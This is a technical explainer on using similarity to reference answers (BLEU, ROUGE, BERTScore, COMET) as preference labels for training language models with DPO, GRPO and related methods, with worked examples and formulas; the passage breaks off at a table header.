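# Similarity to Reference Answers as a Preference Signal for Training Language Models

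## What does it mean to use similarity to a reference as a preference label?

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on judgements that one response to a prompt is better than another. Developers apply them after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. A model that has only been pretrained is about as likely to continue a question as to answer it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gives Bush's name and years in office and stops.

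The preference judgements used in training usually come from people, from a model trained on people's choices, or from another language model. When a good answer to the prompt already exists, a cheaper method is to prefer the response that more closely resembles it. This good answer, which a person or a stronger model may have written, is called the reference answer, and the score for how closely a response resembles it is called a similarity signal.

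*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim et al., 2025) gives an example from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the replies of two models. A user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The researchers had another language model write a reference answer, which has a heading for each language and gives 6.1 billion under both. Response A also had language headings and included the figure 6.1. On BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a response shares with a reference answer, Response A scored 0.18 and Response B scored 0.10. The user had also preferred A.

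Several kinds of judge could have chosen between the two responses. A person reads both and chooses according to their own knowledge and taste. A learned reward model scores each response to the prompt without using a reference answer, and the response with the higher score is preferred. An LLM judge is a language model that receives the prompt, both responses and some instructions, and picks the better response. If it also receives the reference answer, it is called reference-guided. BLEU does not use the prompt, so the request for two languages affects the score only because the reference answer follows it. If the reference answer had given the wrong population, BLEU would have favoured a response that repeated the error.

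### From a comparison to a trained model

Researchers call the language model being trained a policy. For a given prompt, it assigns every possible response a probability equal to the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). All the methods below shift these probabilities, but they differ in what determines whether a given response becomes more or less likely.

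Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. At each position, the model receives the prompt and the answer so far, and the update raises the probability of the answer's next token. The fine-tuned model then generates responses for comparison. Two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected, form a preference pair.

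To learn from such pairs one needs some account of how they arise. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden quality score and that the higher-scoring response wins more often, though not always. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give its formula, which in a shorter notation reads

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

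where $r_A$ is short for $r(x,A)$, the quality score of response $A$ to the prompt $x$, $r_B$ is the score of response $B$ to the same prompt, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each response an even chance. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 per cent.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. This suits a similarity signal, because a BLEU score of 0.18 looks poor on its own but still ranks a response above one that scored 0.10.

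A learned reward model estimates $r$. In the standard method Lambert describes, developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response, and train the whole model to minimise $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. After training, the reward model can score responses that nobody has labelled. In classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

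Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy's own probabilities, measured against those of a frozen copy of the model, can replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and makes the largest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Standard DPO needs only the order within a pair. When BLEU labels the population example, A is chosen, B is rejected, and the 0.08 gap between their scores is discarded.

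Online reinforcement learning preserves the size of the gap between scores. The model being trained generates new responses throughout training, so the data are on-policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean. If four responses earn BLEU scores of 0.18, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.06, the mean is 0.12. The first two are above the mean by 0.06 and 0.02, so they become more probable, and the last two become less probable. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, can work in much the same way. In *Learning from Reference Answers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a REINFORCE-style method called RefAlign, which samples a handful of responses, scores each by its similarity to the reference answer and subtracts the average score.

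None of this depends on where the reward comes from. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists a program that verifies the response, an LLM judge that scores it against a rubric, and a preference reward model. Similarity to a reference answer can also serve as the reward. It is as mechanical as the verifying program, but it doesn't verify correctness, because a response can differ from the reference answer in every sentence and still be right.

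### Two meanings of "reference"

The frozen copy that DPO uses is called the reference policy. It is a model, unrelated to a reference answer, which is a text. The reference policy limits how far training can move the policy, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes it as a behavioural prior. In RLHF, the objective subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from the reference policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

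Papers on similarity signals refer to both reference answers and reference models, so readers have to work out which kind of reference is meant. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "reference outputs" for texts written by the language model DeepSeek-V3 and "reference model" for a term in the DPO formula. The adjective "reference-free" is more confusing. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) applies it to SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, whereas Shi and colleagues apply it to LLM judges that see no reference answer. RefAlign has no reference model but requires reference answers, so it is reference-free only in the first sense.

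Fine-tuning on reference answers can also be combined with preference training. Shi and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the reference answers, then start DPO from that model and use it as the reference policy. The policy therefore begins close to the reference answers, and the DPO objective discourages it from moving far from that starting point.

### What a reference answer saves

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that large, good preference datasets are expensive and time-consuming to collect, and Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a finished model. The number of possible comparisons also grows faster than the number of responses. Comparing every pair among five responses takes ten judgements, while ranking the five by similarity to a reference takes five scores. Shi and colleagues compared every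 pair of five responses for 60,000 prompts, which required 600,000 judgements from a language model.

A learned reward model avoids the repeated labelling, but developers must first train it and then run it alongside the policy. Zhao and colleagues add that developers may need a separate model to penalise harmful behaviour. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU scored responses up to 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training as a whole speeds up by less, because the policy still has to generate the responses.

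The method also needs reference answers, which are easier to obtain for some tasks than for others. Datasets built for SFT already contain one answer per prompt. Chang and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 dataset, which has 939,000 examples. People had written 45.2 per cent of the answers to those prompts, and language models had written the rest. Where no answers exist, a strong model can write them. Shi and colleagues paid about 40 US dollars for DeepSeek-V3's answers to all 60,000 of their prompts.

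The advantage can disappear if an expert has to write each answer from scratch. Rafailov and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good one, which is a large part of why preference data became popular. Chang and colleagues concede that this is true for complex, open-ended tasks. The 40-dollar figure holds only because a capable model was already on sale, and its developer had already paid for whatever preference data went into it. A team that uses a similarity signal can avoid collecting new human preferences, but its final model may still depend on preferences collected earlier.

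Zhao and colleagues give a reason why similarity to a reference might track preference. A reward model trained on pairs learns to favour responses that resemble the chosen ones. They measured the similarity between chosen and rejected responses in about 112,000 pairs from Anthropic HH, a well-known preference dataset, using BERTScore, which compares the meanings of tokens in context. The average was 0.054, hardly more than the near-zero value expected for two random sentences. They argue that because good and bad responses differ so much, similarity to the good one should be informative. The figure supports this argument less than it may seem to, because two good answers to an open question could differ just as much, and the measurement contains no such pairs. Whether similarity to one good answer identifies other good answers has to be tested.

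### Why not fine-tune on the reference answer?

Anyone with a reference answer could skip the ranking and train the model to reproduce the answer. This is ordinary SFT, and it is a strong alternative. Shi and colleagues compared SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers with DPO guided by a strong learned reward model. They applied both methods to the same two starting models and tested the results on two benchmarks. SFT did better in three of the four comparisons.

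The two uses of the answer nonetheless teach the model different things. SFT raises the probability of every token in the reference answer, including the incidental ones. In the population example, the model would be trained to reproduce the layout of the headings and the opening words just as much as the number. SFT doesn't evaluate anything the model would have written by itself. A similarity signal ranks the model's own attempts, and the reference answer never has to become more probable. A response that is worded differently can still gain if it is closer to the reference than the other attempts are, and the rejected attempts provide what Lambert calls negative feedback, about the kinds of response to avoid.

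Training on the model's own attempts also matters because of exposure bias, a gap between how the model is trained and how it is used. During SFT the model always continues from a flawless beginning, the first part of the given answer, but in use it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. Lambert discusses exposure bias in connection with models that learn from a teacher's fixed outputs. In a classical analysis of imitation, a learner that errs at a rate of $\epsilon$ per step on the teacher's path can accumulate a loss of order $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps, because each mistake leads to situations that the teacher never visited. If the teacher corrects the learner on the learner's own path, the loss can fall to order $\epsilon L$. Lambert warns that the bound is only an analogy for language models. The analogy is even looser for a similarity signal, which provides one number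 for a whole response rather than a correction at each step.

Unlike SFT, ranking can only promote something that the model has already produced. If none of the sampled responses contains the figure 6.1 billion, no ordering of them will teach it, and the differences in score will reflect wording and layout. SFT would train the model on the figure directly. Chang and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama-3.1-8B, a weak starting model for chat, and gave it a round of SFT on their 50,000 prompts before they began reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues also found it better to fine-tune on the reference answers first and then rank the model's attempts. In practice, SFT and a similarity signal are usually used together, so researchers need to show that reusing the same answers for ranking adds something that fine-tuning left out.

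### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on that point comes from four tests of how well a model follows instructions. MT-Bench has 80 hand-picked questions with follow-up turns. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts drawn from real users' queries, and a second version, released in April 2025, has 500 harder ones. WildBench has 1,024 complex queries from real users. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's, usually with a correction for length.

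LLM judges score all four. These judges are known to favour longer answers and to be swayed by the order in which the answers appear, and scores can vary widely depending on which judge is used. Chang and colleagues, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, report a score of 37.9 on the first version of Arena-Hard for the official chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. Shi and colleagues, using GPT-4o, report 58.0 on Arena-Hard for the same model. A gap of 20 points between two papers may therefore have nothing to do with training, so a similarity signal can only be compared with its alternatives within one paper and under one judge.

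## How is similarity to a reference answer measured?

Most of the common similarity measures come from machine translation and summarisation, where researchers wanted a quick way to score a system's output against a human-written text. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1. Older measures count shared words. Newer ones compare vectors that a language model computes from the two texts, and a few are also trained on human ratings.

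Suppose a user asks about a medicine, and the reference answer is "The drug is not safe for children". Response A, "The drug is safe for children", contradicts it. Response B, "Children should avoid this medicine", gives the same advice in other words.

The simplest measure counts the single words that the two texts share. If $m$ words match, precision is $m$ divided by the length of the response, and recall is $m$ divided by the length of the reference answer. F1, their harmonic mean, is $2m$ divided by the sum of the two lengths. All six words of A appear in the seven-word reference answer, so its F1 is 12/13, or 0.92. B has five words and shares only "children", so its F1 is 2/12, or 0.17. A scores much higher even though it contradicts the reference answer, because leaving out "not" lowers F1 no more than leaving out any other word.

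### Counting shared words

BLEU extends this count to n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues introduced it for translation in *BLEU*, using n-grams of one to four words. For each $n$, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference answer. A response could inflate this share by repeating a common word, so BLEU clips the count, crediting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The response "the the the the the the the" gets credit for only two of its seven words against the reference "The cat is on the mat", which contains "the" twice.

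Precision would still favour very short responses, so BLEU multiplies the result by a brevity penalty, BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the response and $r$ the length of the reference answer. The exponential term is the geometric mean of the four precisions, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. A's precisions for one, two and three words are 6/6, 4/5 and 2/4, but none of its four-word sequences match because each spans the point where "not" is missing. B has no matching sequence longer than one word. Both therefore score 0, so BLEU cannot rank them.

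Papineni and colleagues expected such zeros to be extremely rare because they pooled the counts over a whole test set. Scoring single responses requires smoothing, which replaces the zeros with small values. Chang and colleagues used smoothing. One common version adds 1 to both the match count and the total count for every $n$ above 1. With this version, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.16.

Pooling also made BLEU less sensitive to chance differences in wording. If every reference translation has "economy of East Asia", a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses heavily on the longer n-grams. Papineni and colleagues warn that scores on individual sentences will often differ from human judgement for this reason, and they rely on averaging to cancel out the differences. A preference label compares only two responses, so it uses BLEU in the way its designers thought least reliable.

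ROUGE approaches the overlap from the other side. Lin, in *ROUGE*, wanted to know how much of a human summary a machine summary had covered, which is a matter of recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{number of matching n-grams}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference answer}}$$

A variant called ROUGE-L drops the fixed $n$ and finds the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words, the reference answer $m$ and the response $n$, then

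$$R = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad P = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2 P}.$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the ordinary F1, and larger values give recall more weight. Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share only the two-word sequence "the gunman" with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the first sentence and 0.5 to the reversed one. Sensitivity to order doesn't help in the drug example, because A has all its words in the right order.

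*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) describes METEOR as computing precision and recall on single words but also accepting matching stems, synonyms and paraphrases, so that "running" can match "run". Precision is still $m$ divided by the length of the response, and recall is still $m$ divided by the length of the reference answer, but $m$ now includes these looser matches. If the synonym list pairs "drug" with "medicine", B has two matches, a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 2/7, both lower than A's.

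| Measure, calculated by hand | A (wrong) | B (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram F1 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| BLEU, smoothed | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-2 recall | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Unigram recall with synonyms, as in METEOR | 0.86 | 0.29 |

### Comparing vectors

Word counts penalise paraphrase even where nothing dangerous is at stake. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU and METEOR both rank "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". Zhang and colleagues designed BERTScore to correct this. It uses an encoder, a language model such as BERT that turns each token into a vector. The vectors are contextual, which means that the same word gets a different vector in a different sentence. BERTScore compares two vectors by their cosine,

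$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a reference answer $y^*$ and a response $y$, it then takes the best match for every token:

$$R = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i \in y^*}\max_{j \in y}\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j \in y}\max_{i \in y^*}\cos(\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

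The table below shows this matching step for B. The cosines are made up for illustration. Bold marks the best match for each word of the reference answer.

| Reference answer | Children | should | avoid | this | medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | **0.60** | 0.35 |
| drug | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 | **0.85** |
| is | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| not | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.25 |
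| safe | 0.35 | 0.35 | **0.50** | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| for | 0.30 | **0.40** | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| children | **0.90** | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Recall is the average of the seven bold figures, 0.62. Precision is the average of the highest figure in each of the five columns, 0.69, and F1 is 0.65. "Avoid" is the best match for both "not" and "safe". BERTScore allows this because it has no equivalent of BLEU's clipping.

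Suppose that six words of the reference answer match their counterparts in A at 0.95 and that the best match for "not" is 0.60. A's recall is then 0.90, its precision 0.95 and its F1 0.92. B scores much higher than it did under the previous measure but still scores below A, because the missing "not" lowers only one of the seven terms in A's recall.

Zhang and colleagues found real cases of the same kind. They compared how human raters and BERTScore ranked 560 German-to-English translations by similarity to a reference, with 1 as the most similar. One translation changed "His car was still running in the driveway" to "His car was still in the driveway". People ranked it 299th and BERTScore ranked it 49th. Another replaced "German" with "English" in a sentence about the language that job-seekers lack. People ranked it 558th and BERTScore ranked it 131st. BERTScore could also rank a sound paraphrase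 too low. For the reference "Currently the majority of staff are men", people ranked "At the moment the men predominate among the staff" 77th and BERTScore ranked it 525th. The researchers chose these examples because the rankings disagreed, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur.

BERTScore detects some changes that word counts miss. Zhang and colleagues tested it on question pairs altered by swapping words, like "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". The task was to score true paraphrases above false ones. Random guessing would succeed 50 per cent of the time, while BLEU succeeded 53 per cent of the time and BERTScore 69 per cent.

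Sentence-embedding similarity represents each whole text as a single vector and computes the same cosine once, between the two vectors. Each vector is often the average of the text's token vectors. If the six tokens that A shares with the reference answer had identical vectors in both sentences, the reference answer's average would lie one seventh of the way from A's average towards the vector for "not". A contextual encoder can also change those six vectors, so the real distance could be larger. The score doesn't show which words matched, and it can't be adjusted afterwards to give some words more weight. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, suggest BLEU where fine differences in wording matter, as in translation, and BERTScore or embedding cosine where broad meaning matters more.

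### Measures trained on human ratings

Unlike the formulas so far, *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) is fitted to human ratings. It feeds the reference answer and the response into BERT together and takes one vector $\mathbf{v}$ that represents the pair. A linear layer turns this vector into a predicted rating, $\hat{y} = W\mathbf{v} + b$, and training minimises the squared difference between the prediction and a human rating.

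Human ratings are scarce, so the researchers first trained the model on artificial data. They made about 6.5 million altered copies of 1.8 million Wikipedia passages by filling in masked words, translating into another language and back, and deleting words. For each pair of passage and altered copy, the model learned to predict several scores, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore. It also learned to predict whether one text entails or contradicts the other, which is the distinction needed in the drug example. The researchers then trained the model on human ratings.

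COMET, a measure for translation, also takes the source sentence, which plays the part of the prompt. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained one version to predict human scores, as BLEURT does. Another version learns from pairs in which people rated one translation above the other. It represents each text as a vector and adjusts the encoder until the better translation $y^+$ lies closer than the worse one $y^-$ to both the source $x$ and the reference $y^*$:

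$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{0,\, d(x,y^+) - d(x,y^-) + \epsilon\} + \max\{0,\, d(y^*,y^+) - d(y^*,y^-) + \epsilon\}$$

The function $d$ is the distance between two vectors, and $\epsilon$ is the margin by which the better translation must be closer than the worse one to the source and the reference. To score a new translation, COMET computes the harmonic mean $f$ of the translation's distances from the source and the reference, and returns $1/(1+f)$.

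A COMET model trained on human choices between two outputs is very close to a learned reward model. Their losses differ slightly: the reward model's Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the preferred output's lead in score grows, whereas COMET's reaches zero once that lead meets a set margin. The main remaining difference is that COMET needs a reference answer to score an output. Using COMET or BLEURT as a similarity signal therefore reintroduces human judgements, mostly of translations. Such measures can also go out of date, as reward models can. Sellam and colleagues point out that a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019.

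BERTScore also depends partly on human ratings, which Zhang and colleagues used to choose the encoder layer that supplies the vectors.

### Choices that change the ranking

A paper that reports using BERTScore or ROUGE has still left several settings open, and some of them can reverse a preference label.

**Recall or F1.** Recall does not penalize anything a response adds to the reference answer, including padding and errors. Suppose response C repeats the reference answer about the drug and adds twenty words of other advice. Its unigram recall is 1.00, higher than the false response A's 0.86, but its F1 is 14/34, or 0.41, far lower than A's.

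Whether recall or precision works better depends on the task. For twelve image-captioning systems, Zhang and colleagues correlated BERTScore with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The correlation was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. For translation, they found F1 the most reliable. On a set of shortened texts, recall correlated best with people's ratings of meaning, and precision with their ratings of grammar. Zhao and colleagues use recall in RefAlign.

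**Encoder and layer.** An encoder produces a different set of vectors at each layer. Zhang and colleagues got the best agreement with human ratings from layer 17 of 24 in RoBERTa-large but from layer 7 of 24 in XLNet-large, and agreement fell in the final layers. In one of their comparisons, fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs marked as entailing, contradicting or neither, raised correlation with human ratings for all seven language pairs, by between 0.003 and 0.028. Zhao and colleagues also used an encoder fine-tuned on MNLI. Even after this training, a score averaged over many matched tokens can fail to reflect a contradiction.

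**Word weights.** BERTScore can give rare words more weight by multiplying each match by the word's inverse document frequency, the negative logarithm of the share of reference answers that contain it. This weighting raised the captioning correlation from 0.89 to 0.92 and made little difference in translation. It would make the drug example worse, because if half of all reference answers contain "not" and one in a thousand contains "drug", then "drug" counts ten times as much as "not".

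**Rescaling.** Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the range. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate a baseline $b$, the average score of a million random sentence pairs, and report $(R-b)/(1-b)$ instead of the raw recall $R$. They rescale precision and F1 the same way. One German-to-English system had a raw F1 of 0.943 and a rescaled F1 of 0.664, which implies that two unrelated English sentences score about 0.83 on average. The same calculation gives a baseline of about 0.61 for an English-to-German system, which needed a different encoder, so raw scores from different encoders are not comparable.

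Rescaling keeps responses in the same order but widens the gaps between their scores, almost sixfold when the baseline is 0.83. It can also give unrelated texts negative scores. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) clips BERTScore F1 to the range from 0 to 1 before using it as a reward. If the scores have been rescaled, such clipping gives every response below the baseline the same reward, 0.

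**Length adjustment.** BLEU's brevity penalty can dominate the score when the reference answer is much longer than the response. Chang and colleagues found that reference answers from Gemini-2.5-Pro were 4.5 times as long as the responses they were used to score. At that ratio, the penalty multiplies the score by about 0.03, and a response 10 per cent longer than its rival gets a multiplier 50 per cent higher. Reference answers from Claude-3.7-Sonnet were 1.6 times as long as the responses, which reduces that advantage to 16 per cent. Across the models that wrote reference answers, a larger gap in length went with lower agreement between BLEU and users (a correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that unmatched n-grams accumulate in long texts and obscure the signal.

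Ghosh and colleagues multiply BERTScore by a similar penalty, $e^{1-\text{longer}/\text{shorter}}$, which lowers the score whichever text is longer. Zhao and colleagues offset recall's tolerance of long responses with a gentler factor:

$$\text{reward} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{C+|y|}\right) R$$

The constant $C$ controls how strongly the factor favours short responses. With a multiplier like this, rescaling recall can change which response scores higher. For example, suppose $C = 100$, a 50-token response has a raw recall of 0.900, and a 250-token response has 0.902. With raw recall, the shorter response scores higher, by 0.906 to 0.905. If recall is first rescaled with a baseline of 0.83, the longer response scores higher, by 0.425 to 0.415.

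**Truncation.** BLEU and ROUGE count every word, but an encoder accepts a limited number of tokens. BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512, and scoring software usually drops the rest. Two 800-token responses with the same first 512 tokens therefore get the same BERTScore, even if they reach opposite conclusions. Long reference answers are cut off in the same way. Zhao and colleagues capped responses at 384 tokens in their safety experiments, which largely avoids the problem, but essays and long programs can easily exceed the limit.

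**Several reference answers.** More reference answers give a correct paraphrase more chances to match. BLEU pools them, so a response can match phrases from different reference answers, and its brevity penalty uses the one closest in length to the response. ROUGE and BERTScore compare the response with each reference answer separately and keep the highest score. Scores rise with the number of reference answers, so they are comparable only when that number is the same. Papineni and colleagues gave the same human translator a BLEU score of 0.26 with two references and 0.35 with four.

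If the drug question had a second reference answer, "Children should not take this medicine", B's best unigram F1 would rise from 0.17 to 0.73. A's would stay at 0.92, because only a response's highest score counts and an extra reference answer can't lower it. B would outscore A only if one of the reference answers matched B's wording almost exactly.

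## How do similarity scores become a training signal?

To build preference pairs for DPO, developers usually sample several responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model and score them all. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, call this the conventional strategy and note that five samples per prompt already work well. Their scores come from a learned reward model. To use similarity instead, developers score each response by comparing it with the reference answer and leave the other steps unchanged.

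Suppose five responses to a prompt score 0.71, 0.64, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.41. The first and last form the pair, and the other three drop out. For this pair, the DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues define is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses. Each log-ratio measures how much training has changed a response's log-probability. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference policy. With a smaller $\beta$, the log-ratios must change more to lower the loss by the same amount.

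Before training, the two policies are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose training then raises the chosen response's log-ratio to +5 and lowers the rejected one's to −5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, and the loss falls to 0.313. The change per token is small, since a shift of +5 spread over a 200-token response makes each token about 2.5 per cent more probable.

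The size of each update also changes. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient is multiplied by a weight. For this pair, the weight is 0.50 at the start and 0.27 after the shifts. If the shifts had gone in the wrong direction, it would be 0.73.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Shifts of −5 and −15 also give a loss of 0.313, although they make the chosen response less probable than it was before training. The reference answer only determines which response is $y_c$ and which is $y_r$, and doesn't appear in the formula.

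### Order and size

The scores don't appear in the formula either, so DPO would make the same update if the two responses had scored 0.71 and 0.70.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy treats the two cases differently. In the ideal result given by Rafailov and colleagues, the policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With similarity as the reward $r$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of the response that scored 0.71 relative to the one that scored 0.41 would increase by a factor of $e^{3}$, or about 20. For the responses that scored 0.64 and 0.62, the factor would be only 1.2.

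If 73 per cent of people prefer A to B, the opposing labels in DPO balance when the expression inside $\sigma$ reaches 1. A similarity measure always ranks the same two texts the same way, so there is no such stopping point. The loss for a pair keeps falling as the log-ratios move apart, however small the original difference in score.

GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses all five scores. The original version subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, applies to every token of the response. In the example, the mean is 0.592 and the standard deviation is 0.100.

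| Similarity score | Role in DPO | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | chosen | +1.18 |
| 0.64 | unused | +0.48 |
| 0.62 | unused | +0.28 |
| 0.58 | unused | −0.12 |
| 0.41 | rejected | −1.81 |

The last response gets the largest advantage in absolute terms because its score is furthest from the others. Dividing by the standard deviation removes part of the information about how far apart the scores are. Scores of 0.602, 0.595, 0.593, 0.589 and 0.572 have gaps one tenth as large but produce the same five advantages. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts whose responses barely differ in score, and mentions a proposal to drop the division. When the scores measure similarity, the division means that five near-identical paraphrases can change the model as much as five very different answers.

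The division also makes the rescaling of BERTScore irrelevant, since subtracting a baseline and dividing by a constant does not change the advantages. When a group has two responses with different scores, the advantages are always the same two numbers, so GRPO uses only which response scored higher, as DPO does. Chang and colleagues use BLEU as a GRPO reward.

Unlike GRPO, the standard DPO pipeline samples every pair from the model as it was before training. *DeepSeekMath* compared samples from the initial model with fresh samples from the model being trained, using a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own solutions that reach the right answer. On two mathematics benchmarks, both worked about equally well early in training, but fresh samples worked better later. The experiment used correct answers rather than similarity, but similarity pairs should also become less useful during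 training, because the model gradually stops making the mistakes that the rejected responses contain.

### SLiC and BRIO

Researchers trained models on similarity rankings before DPO existed. They were concerned that fine-tuning datasets typically have one target text per input, so the model never learns which of two other texts is better. In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this problem in news summarisation. They had BART, a pretrained model, generate several summaries of each article, then compared the ones with the best and worst ROUGE scores against the human-written summary. BART gave the better one a higher probability only 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

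They then sorted the candidates by ROUGE and trained the model so that its probabilities followed that order. The 54.8 per cent rose to 79.6, and the ROUGE-1 score of the model's own summaries on the CNN/DailyMail dataset rose from 44.3 to 47.8 out of 100. They had to continue ordinary fine-tuning on the human-written summaries during this training, because a model trained on the ranking loss alone could still score summaries but could no longer write them.

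Later that year, *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman et al., 2022) presented a more general method called sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). A fine-tuned model generates candidates for its training inputs, and SLiC compares each candidate with the target text, which serves as the reference answer.

The similarity function extends BERTScore:

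$$s(y, y^*; x) = F_1 + F_2 + F_4 + F_8$$

Each $F_n$ is an F1 score computed as in BERTScore, but over spans of $n$ consecutive tokens. The longer spans could help with the drug example. Every four-word span of "The drug is not safe for children" contains "not", so omitting that word affects every term in the four-word recall but only one of the seven terms in the single-word recall. Partial matches still get partial credit, so the penalty may remain small.

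The vectors come from the decoder of the model in training, after the model has processed the input $x$. The same response can therefore score differently under different prompts, unlike with BLEU or ordinary BERTScore. The method also needs no second model, and it avoids training directly on ROUGE, which the researchers used for evaluation.

Zhao, Khalman and colleagues compared four losses. The simplest, the rank loss, takes a random pair of candidates in which $y^+$ is closer to the target text than $y^-$:

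$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; \delta - \log P(y^+ \mid x) + \log P(y^- \mid x)\}$$

This loss reaches zero once $y^+$ leads by $\delta$ in log-probability. Two other losses have the same form but vary the required lead. The margin loss makes the lead proportional to the difference in similarity, and the list-wise loss, from BRIO, makes it proportional to the difference in rank. The table shows all three losses applied to the earlier scores.

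| Loss | Required lead of 0.71 over 0.41 | Required lead of 0.64 over 0.62 | Average gain in ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
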